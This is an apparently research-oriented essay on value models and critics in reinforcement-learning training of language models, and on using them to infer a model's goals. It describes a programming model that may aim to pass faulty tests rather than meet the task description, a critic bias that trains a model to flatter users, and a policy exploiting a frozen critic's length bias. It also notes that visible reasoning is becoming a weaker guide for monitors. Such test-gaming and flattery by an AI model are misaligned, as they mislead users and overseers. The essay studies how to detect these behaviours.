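*Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) uses a value model while the policy is still learning. Its method, APIVIS, samples three answers per prompt directly and three by search, then trains the policy with GRPO on all six. The policy also learns to imitate searched passages that the value model rates as improvements. The value model stays frozen throughout.

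A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 40.0% on four math benchmarks, compared with 36.8% for GRPO. Training took about three times as long, and each result comes from one run. A version with a different tree search and without the imitation step scored 36.3%, so adding search is not enough to improve on GRPO.

The paper proves that search with exact values can't make the policy worse on average. With forecasts that are off by at most $\epsilon$ and up to $K$ searched points per answer, the guarantee becomes

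$$V^{\text{search}} \ge V^{\pi} - 2K\epsilon$$

The main experiment used $K = 10$. For a right-or-wrong reward, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The experiment suggests that search does better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't show why.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the value model ranked candidates from the trained policies, using 35 prompts. The rank correlation was 0.24 for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 0.15 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. For the larger policy, the confidence interval included zero, and choosing the top-ranked candidate brought no improvement. Yet during training, searched answers earned an average of 0.054 more reward than direct ones. The value model may have become less useful as the policy improved, or it may have ranked candidates poorly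 all along and helped in other ways.

### When the policy changes

A value model reflects only the policy whose answers it was trained on, so its forecasts tend to be too low for a stronger policy. This may be one reason search helped the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so little. On the 2025 AIME, search reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning also looked too different from the value model's training text.

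An old value model remains more useful when the policy has changed less. Zhoubian and colleagues used the value model they had fitted to the original Qwen3-8B with the policy produced by two rounds of ReST-GRPO. It raised accuracy on APPS from 56.5% to 63.0%, compared with 64.2% for a newly fitted model, so the old model provided more than four fifths of the new model's improvement.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a frozen network over a longer period of training. They took a critic from a PPO run on math problems after 800 steps, froze it, and used it in place of the checker. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the critic's final forecast, corrected for answer length, exceeded a threshold.

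Over about 300 further steps, the critic ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as before, but the threshold that best separated them moved between 0.33 and 0.64. The share of answers that earned a reward started within one percentage point of the true success rate and ended about five points above it. A frozen value model can therefore remain useful for comparing answers after its scores stop being reliable probabilities. The policy trained this way averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, and one trained with the real checker averaged 41.8%. Both started at 40.0%, and with gains this small the test could not distinguish them well.

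The $V_0$ model takes a fresh record of the policy's results as input, so it doesn't need refitting when the policy changes. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) combines $V_0$'s predictions with small groups of sampled answers. Both estimate only the prompt's value, so they can't guide a search within an answer.

### When search leaves the training data behind

Search favors prefixes with high forecasts, including those the value model overestimates. Suppose eight candidates have the same true value, and their forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest forecast will be too high by 0.14 on average. A plot of the forecasts along a searched answer will therefore be too optimistic, even if the value model is unbiased on ordinary answers.

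Training against the forecast exploits its errors more thoroughly. Li and colleagues found that among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, their critic gave longer ones lower scores. In an earlier run that used the uncorrected forecast as the reward, the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Another policy, trained with the full correction for length but no threshold, briefly reached 29.2% on AIME 2026 before falling to 16.2%. The best result with a real checker was 25.0%. Replacing the continuous score with a threshold removed the incentive to keep raising the score.

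A new token limit can also make the critic's forecasts invalid. When Li and colleagues cut long answers to 1,024 tokens, 88% of the prefixes that scored above the threshold came from answers that ended up right. When they instead made the policy stop at 1,024 tokens, only 21% of those above the threshold were right. Less than 1% of answers finished within that limit, so the true values were close to zero, but the critic had learned to forecast success under a much higher limit. Tests on shortened answers alone would not have revealed this error.

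### Prompt difficulty can hide weak ranking

Like PPO's critics, a fitted value model can score well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues calculated the AUC over all answers and again within each problem. They scored 1,024 answers at several points, using each answer's final correctness as the label.

| Tokens read | AUC, all answers | AUC, same problem | Variance of forecasts due to the problem |
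|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |

After 256 tokens, the overall AUC is very high, but the critic's values barely distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Those values may still be correct, because if all eight attempts have the same chance of success at that point, their true values are equal and no forecast could rank them. Repeated continuations from each prefix could show whether the chances are equal, which one outcome per attempt can't.

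The score of 0.836 at 4,096 tokens is encouraging, but some of it comes from easy comparisons, because 62% of the answers had finished by then and those that later hit the 5,120-token limit were rarely right. In a larger test on complete answers, the AUC within a problem was 0.84 overall but 0.75 among answers that finished within the limit.

### Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of prefixes with a forecast of 0.7 lead to correct answers. Li and colleagues saved their critic every 100 steps and tested each saved version on the same sets of answers. In the table, precision is the share of correct answers among those scored above a fixed threshold of 0.52.

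| Critic | AUC, all answers | AUC, same problem | Precision | Forecasts outside 0 to 1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 0.923 | 0.776 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.46 |
| Step 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 0.54 | 56% | 1.08 |
| Step 800 | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.88 | 8% | 0.54 |

Between steps 200 and 300, both measures of ranking improved, yet precision fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Adding 0.5 to every forecast would have a similar effect, because it would leave the ranking unchanged but push many wrong answers over the threshold. Li and colleagues had chosen the threshold for the step-800 critic, and choosing a new one for step 300 would have restored much of the lost precision. A researcher looking only at the AUC would not have known to do this.

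A constant shift in the forecasts does not affect a search that picks the better of two blocks, but it does change a weighted vote. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 give the first answer nine times the weight of the second. Adding 0.5 to both makes them 1.4 and 0.6, which reduces the ratio to about 2.3. The shift would most mislead anyone who reads the forecast as a probability.

A test of a value model needs to measure both calibration and ranking, because a network that always outputs the prompt's success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't rank attempts at that prompt. The test should measure ranking within each prompt and calibration at several points in the answer.

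### What a gain from search proves

If search with a value model beats the same search with random choices, the model must predict success better than chance, though not necessarily well. Suppose two blocks have values of 0.3 and 0.5. Choosing at random gives an expected value of 0.40, and a value model that picks the better block 60% of the time raises this to 0.42. Such small gains can noticeably improve a final vote when they are repeated over several blocks and hundreds of answers.

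The gain does not show that the policy computes the same quantity. The value models in Value-Guided Search and *KARL* receive only text, so they can't read a forecast from the policy's hidden states. *KARL*'s value model is a Qwen network, while its policy is built on GLM 4.5 Air, which comes from a different developer. The value model could learn from thousands of attempts that those using a certain kind of query usually fail, even if nothing inside the policy represents that fact.

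## What does interpretability lose when no critic was trained?

A researcher studying a GRPO model has no ready-made forecast of reward at each token and no record of how one developed during training. How much this loss matters depends on what a critic would have added to the other readouts.

### Six value readouts compared

| Readout | What it measures | Detail | Main cost | Did it shape the policy? |
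|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO critic | Expected reward under the policy at that point in training, less any penalties still to come | Every token | Training a second network, often as large as the policy | Yes, through the advantages |
| Group mean | Average reward of the policy's answers to a prompt | One number per prompt | None beyond the answers GRPO samples anyway | Yes, as the baseline |
| Repeated sampling | Expected reward under any saved policy, with a known margin of error | Any chosen prefix | Dozens or hundreds of continuations per prefix | Only in methods such as VinePPO |
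| Hidden-state probe | Whatever outcome the researcher used as the label | The prompt or any token | Labeled answers and a small regression | Only in methods such as POISE |
| Log-ratio | How much training changed a token's probability; an advantage only under strict conditions | Every token | One pass each of the policy and the reference model | Usually no; it is a result of training |
| Value model fitted later | Expected reward under the finished policy | Every token | Labeled answers and a second network | No |

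These readouts can differ for the same text. In the 17 × 6 example, the true value after "60 + 42" is 0.90. A critic whose forecast stays flat might still give 0.60, and the group mean would stay near 0.57 because it estimates only the value of the prompt. A hundred continuations sampled from that point would give 0.90, plus or minus 0.03. The log-ratio would be positive if training had made "42" more likely, but its size would have no fixed relation to the 0.30 rise in value.

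The readouts also differ greatly in how much compute a broad search would take. Suppose a researcher wants to scan 10,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each for places where the value changes. A critic would have to read 40 million tokens. Sampling 64 continuations at every hundredth token would mean generating about 51 billion tokens, if each continuation runs 2,000 tokens on average. Labeling the data for a new value model could take fewer tokens than that, since Value-Guided Search used just over 30 billion.

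A fitted value model can do most of what a critic does for a finished policy, but researchers can't use it to explain how training shaped the policy, because it wasn't used in training.

### What only a training-time critic supplies

A PPO critic's errors can change what the policy learns. If the forecast is the true value plus an error $e$, and $\gamma = 1$, then generalized advantage estimation adds the following to a token's advantage:

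$$-e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\big[e(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, e(s_{t+2}) + \lambda^2 e(s_{t+3}) + \dots\big]$$

The critic's error on the prefix before a token acts like a baseline, so it adds noise but no bias. Its errors on later prefixes can bias the update, because the choice of token affects which prefixes follow. Suppose the critic overrates every prefix that contains a compliment to the user by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 tokens still to come, the token that completes the compliment gets about 0.099 of undeserved credit, even if compliments have no effect on the final reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the token gets no undeserved credit.

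A researcher with the saved critic could discover that this error had led the model to flatter users. GRPO trains no critic, so a run leaves no such record, but there are also no critic errors to explain. If a GRPO model flatters its users, the researcher can still look for the cause in the reward and the training data.

Critics saved throughout training also record how the value forecasts changed. A researcher could use them to find, for example, that the forecast after a compliment began to rise between steps 200 and 400. A researcher can rebuild this history for a GRPO run if the developer saved the policy's checkpoints, the scorer and the sampling settings. Sampling 64 continuations of 4,000 tokens for each of 1,000 prefixes at each of 20 checkpoints would take about 5 billion tokens. If the developer also logged each group's rewards, those logs already contain the history of the prompt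 values.

Researchers can train the missing critic after the run. Because this critic never influences the policy, training it requires only the answers and their rewards, in the order the run produced them. A run with 1,000 updates, 1,024 answers per update and 8,000 tokens per answer produces 8.2 billion tokens, which take up only about 33 GB at four bytes per token.

A developer could use a similar log to approximately reproduce a deleted PPO critic if they also kept the critic's starting weights, its settings and the per-token penalties. Keeping the critic, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues recommended in 2023, is simpler. A developer who has saved only the final policy can't recover the training history.

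A critic's forecasts also have the advantage that nobody chose them to support a theory. With a probe, the researcher picks the label, the layer and the position, and may try many combinations. Twenty labels and 30 layers make 600 probes. If all of them were guessing at random and their results were independent, the best would still score about 61% accuracy on a test of 200 examples, half of them positive. The critic's target and weights were already fixed before anyone decided to test for flattery. But a researcher can still go through thousands of a critic's forecasts and report only the striking ones. Choosing the test in advance, or confirming the result on new prompts, protects against selective reporting with any readout.

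### What a value head revealed about a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) provides a good example of a value head helping researchers understand a trained agent, though the agent was much simpler than a language model. Jacob Hilton and colleagues used PPO to train a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

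The researchers measured how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the forecast by raising the layer's activity from zero to its actual level and adding up each part's effect along the way. They then grouped the contributions and overlaid them on the game image. Coins usually raised the forecast, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered it.

They also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. In one, the prediction rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

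Hilton and colleagues checked their interpretation by editing the network's weights to remove the feature that seemed to detect buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. The agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent after the edit, since it failed 32.20% of levels when the researchers made them invisible.

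This edit could affect the agent's play because one network produced both the value estimate and the policy. Its last layer had ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the possible actions, so the policy could also use the features that mattered to the value estimate. A language model's critic is usually a separate network, so the same edit to it would not change what the model writes.

The game also made the network easier to interpret. Each coin appears at a particular place in the image, so the researchers could see which object a feature responded to. An assumption in a proof or the tone of a reply can't be located in a picture this way, and *Understanding RL Vision* leaves open which methods work best for networks without visual input. Critics' forecasts are also flat on long reasoning, which would give researchers fewer sudden changes to investigate.

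The variety of training levels also affected how many features researchers could interpret. With 100 levels, two researchers judged about 20% of the features interpretable, on average over two runs, compared with 84% with 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diversity makes features interpretable highly unproven. If the hypothesis holds for language models, a critic trained on a narrow set of math problems could be hard to interpret even if its forecasts were accurate.

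### When the critic and the policy favor different things

Other researchers placed the same published agent in a slightly different version of CoinRun, with the coin moved elsewhere in the levels. The agent ran to the right-hand end and touched the coin only by chance. This is evidence against the natural reading of the CoinRun displays, that the agent had learned to seek the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined this kind of failure with newly trained agents. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the end of the level. The researchers compared the critic's average forecast over 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic had learned to value the end of the level, where the coin used to be. Its forecast was much higher there than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

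When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's forecast was highest just before the wall. The agent would have stopped there if the policy had matched the critic, but it went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, while the reward came from the coin. The policy and the critic were outputs of the same network, so sharing a network doesn't guarantee that they generalize in the same way.

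### Is a critic the natural place to look for values?

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain, argues in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that what we call human values may largely be a critic's estimates. He starts from dopamine experiments. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's brain gradually learns to release dopamine at the light instead of at the food. If food follows only half the time, the light triggers about half as much dopamine. This dopamine release resembles the one-step error $\delta_t$ that PPO calculates from its critic.

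Herd proposes that the same system evaluates abstract ideas. When a person values freedom, the concept of freedom would trigger a high estimate from their internal critic. In an AI system built this way, the critic would be a convenient place for developers to read how strongly the system would pursue whatever it was currently representing. They could also prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then increase the weights from the active concepts to the critic.

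Herd acknowledges that the evidence from animals covers short and simple predictions, so the extension to abstract ideas is a hypothesis. He also acknowledges that developers would still have to decode the concepts that feed into the critic and decide which values to instill, and that the values might change later.

The best objection comes from a commenter on Herd's essay, who points out that most people don't want to take heroin, even though their reward system would respond strongly to it. The commenter argues that this aversion is stored through experience in the actor, the part that chooses actions. Someone who examined only the critic would get the person's values wrong. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall is a simple case of the same problem.

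Herd replies that the critic directly controls behavior when people think before they act. A person who imagines the consequences of addiction uses the critic to estimate how bad they would be. This reply is reasonable for a system that uses its critic to make choices, such as a language model running PPO-MCTS or another value-guided search. An ordinary PPO model generates text without using its critic. For that model, and for one trained with GRPO, Herd's argument applies only if the policy itself contains forecasts and uses them to choose.

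### Is little lost because critics only track reward?

The opposite position is that a critic only predicts the training reward, which researchers can also estimate by sampling, and that two policies with different goals can have identical critics. On this view, losing the critic is somewhat inconvenient but removes no evidence about goals.

Real critics are imperfect, but their errors can be informative. The CoinRun critic didn't track reward in the test levels. It predicted high reward near the wall, even though reaching the wall had never earned reward by itself. A developer who saw this would learn that the training levels had failed to separate the coin from its location, and could suspect that the policy had made a similar mistake, although the critic's error wouldn't identify the policy's actual preference.

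But this warning doesn't require a critic from the original run. The coin and the wall always appear together in those levels, so a value model fitted to them later could easily make the same error. The reply shows that learned forecasts are worth testing on unusual cases, and such tests are still possible for a model trained without a critic.

To study goals more directly, a researcher can fit a value function to a model's choices instead of its rewards. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal square in a text maze. Their value function is a weighted sum of the model's hidden-state features, $g(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$. They chose the weights $\theta$ to make the model's own moves as probable as possible under

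$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(s_{a'})}}$$

where $s_a$ is the state that move $a$ leads to. A state gets a high value if the model tends to move there, whether or not that helps it reach the goal.

On held-out states, this function predicted 29.2% of the moves from hidden states before the model reasoned and 45.2% from hidden states afterwards. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25% right. The method measures something closer to a preference than a critic does, but its estimates are rough, it can't distinguish a preference from a habit, and it needs a small world in which the result of every move is known.

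### Testing two candidate goals without a critic

For a model that writes long answers, starting with two specific hypotheses is more practical. For example, a developer might use GRPO to train a model to write programs, with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests. The model may aim to write programs that match the description, or it may aim to pass the tests. The two goals lead to the same programs as long as the tests are sound.

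The obvious alternative to a value readout is to ask the model or read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models are doing, which makes internal readouts more valuable.

The researcher checks whether the goals agreed in training by scoring a sample of logged answers against both the tests and a stricter, independent check of the description. Even rare disagreements can matter. In the 2021 CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. If the logs contain many faulty tests, the model has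 practiced choosing between the goals, and its behavior in such cases may simply be what training rewarded.

**Estimate both values by sampling.** From a given prefix $s$, the researcher samples $n$ programs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and calculates how often each goal is met:

$$\hat V_D(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k D(y_k), \qquad \hat V_T(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k T(y_k)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the program does what the description specifies, and $T$ is 1 if it passes the tests. A PPO critic would have predicted only $V_T$, since training never rewarded $D$ separately. The comparison therefore needs a measurement that no critic from this run could have provided.

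One step is to find cases where the goals conflict. For example, suppose the description asks for the median of a list and defines it as the average of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, the median is 2.5, but one visible test has 2 as the expected output. If 72 of 100 programs follow the description, 18 pass the faulty test, and 10 do neither, then $\hat V_D = 0.72$ and $\hat V_T = 0.18$.

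Some of the 18 programs might have passed by accident. A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin also sometimes runs into it, and the CoinRun researchers used an invisible coin to measure how often this happened. The researcher can likewise hide the faulty test from the model and count again. If 2 of 100 programs then pass it, seeing the test raised the pass rate by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.

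A habit can also look like a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) removed the door from a maze but left the now useless key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Similarly, a programming model might copy the number 2 from a test because programs often contain values from their tests.

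The conflict may also be ambiguous to the model. A programmer trying to satisfy the user might reasonably treat a test as the more precise statement of what the user wants. The researcher should therefore include tasks in which the user says that the test is wrong but will still determine the score.

A researcher could fit one probe to predict whether the program will follow the description and another to predict whether it will pass the tests. On ordinary tasks the two labels are identical, so the probes would be too. The training data therefore has to include many cases where the description and the tests conflict, and the evaluation should check whether each probe still works when the other label is held fixed. If the model nearly always follows the description, there will be few examples of it satisfying the tests instead. Starting the model from partial programs written by others would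 produce more of these examples, although its hidden states might be unusual on text it would not have written.

Testing the method on models whose goals are better known also helps. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) provides a template. It trained two small sets of added weights for a language model, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of exploiting a scoring rule, then trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect the exploitation while the model was writing. If a researcher's probes can't distinguish a version of the programming model trained to follow the description from one trained to follow the tests, their failure on the original model means little.

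*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such probes will generally fail because networks can realize the same goal in many different ways. It reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, in which a classifier could not learn to recognize the task from a network's weights. This is a good reason not to treat a failed probe as proof that a goal is absent. But recognizing a goal from the raw weights of separately trained networks is a different problem from comparing hidden states within one model, where the researcher can change one detail of the prompt and keep everything else the same.

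The researcher can intervene on the information about each goal. They prepare a second version of the median task in which the faulty test expects 3 instead of 2. They record the model's hidden activity on the second version and insert it, at the places the probe relies on, while the model works on the first. If the model now writes a program that returns 3, its choice depends on the inserted information about the test. A matching experiment changes the description instead of the test.

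Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, showed that transplants of this kind can work. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on prompts that listed two to four operations to program in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between tokens) whose output encoded the next operation before the model began to write it. A readout from the indentation at the start of the line matched the coming operation at least 90% of the time. Transplanting this output from a Python program into a C++ one made the model write the same operation in C++, with an average success rate of about 87%. A language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

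Their removal experiments show why a negative result needs care, because information can control a model's behavior even if other heads can supply it when one set is blocked. When the researchers blocked the upper-layer heads outside the set of 122 from reading the description of the next operation, the model performed almost as well as before. It also still worked when they blocked the 122 heads instead, and failed only when they blocked a broader set of 250.

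Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task in its prompt instead of carrying the goal forward, so a change at a single token might not last. The researcher may need to maintain the intervention while the model writes. The prompts in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments stated the operations. For a goal acquired in training, the model may have no such text to reread, and researchers might have to look for the goal elsewhere.

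Okcu and colleagues stopped their maze agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The agent typically settled on its final move about halfway through, and when the text announced a choice, it typically did so 523 tokens later. Editing the hidden states at the end of the reasoning could therefore be too late. In their tests, replacing the reasoning text with text from another decision redirected the agent's move, but editing the hidden states gave only limited control, even though probes could read them well.

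The table lists the main possible results for the programming model.

| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Most programs follow the description in conflict cases | The policy doesn't simply do whatever passes the tests | Whether it noticed the conflict, and whether it would choose the same way on harder tasks |
| Many programs pass the faulty test, far more than when it is hidden | Seeing the test changes what the model writes | Whether the model aims to pass, copies values from tests out of habit, or trusts the test as a statement of the user's wishes |
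| Both probes predict well in conflict cases | The hidden states contain information about both outcomes | Whether the policy uses either kind of information |
| One or both probes fail | The probe couldn't extract the information | Whether it is stored in another layer or in a form the probe can't read |
| Changing the test information alters the program, but changing the description information doesn't | The choice depends on the tests in these tasks | Whether the model has a third goal that usually coincides with passing tests |
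| Neither change has an effect | This intervention doesn't control the choice | Whether the model ignores the information, has a backup copy, or had already decided |

The model could plausibly have a third goal, different from the two being compared. If the CoinRun researchers had compared only the coin with the wall, they would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Testing the agent with a wall it could pass through showed that it was just moving right. For the programming model, a third candidate might be to write a program that looks correct to a quick reader, and the researcher would need new conflict cases to test for that goal.
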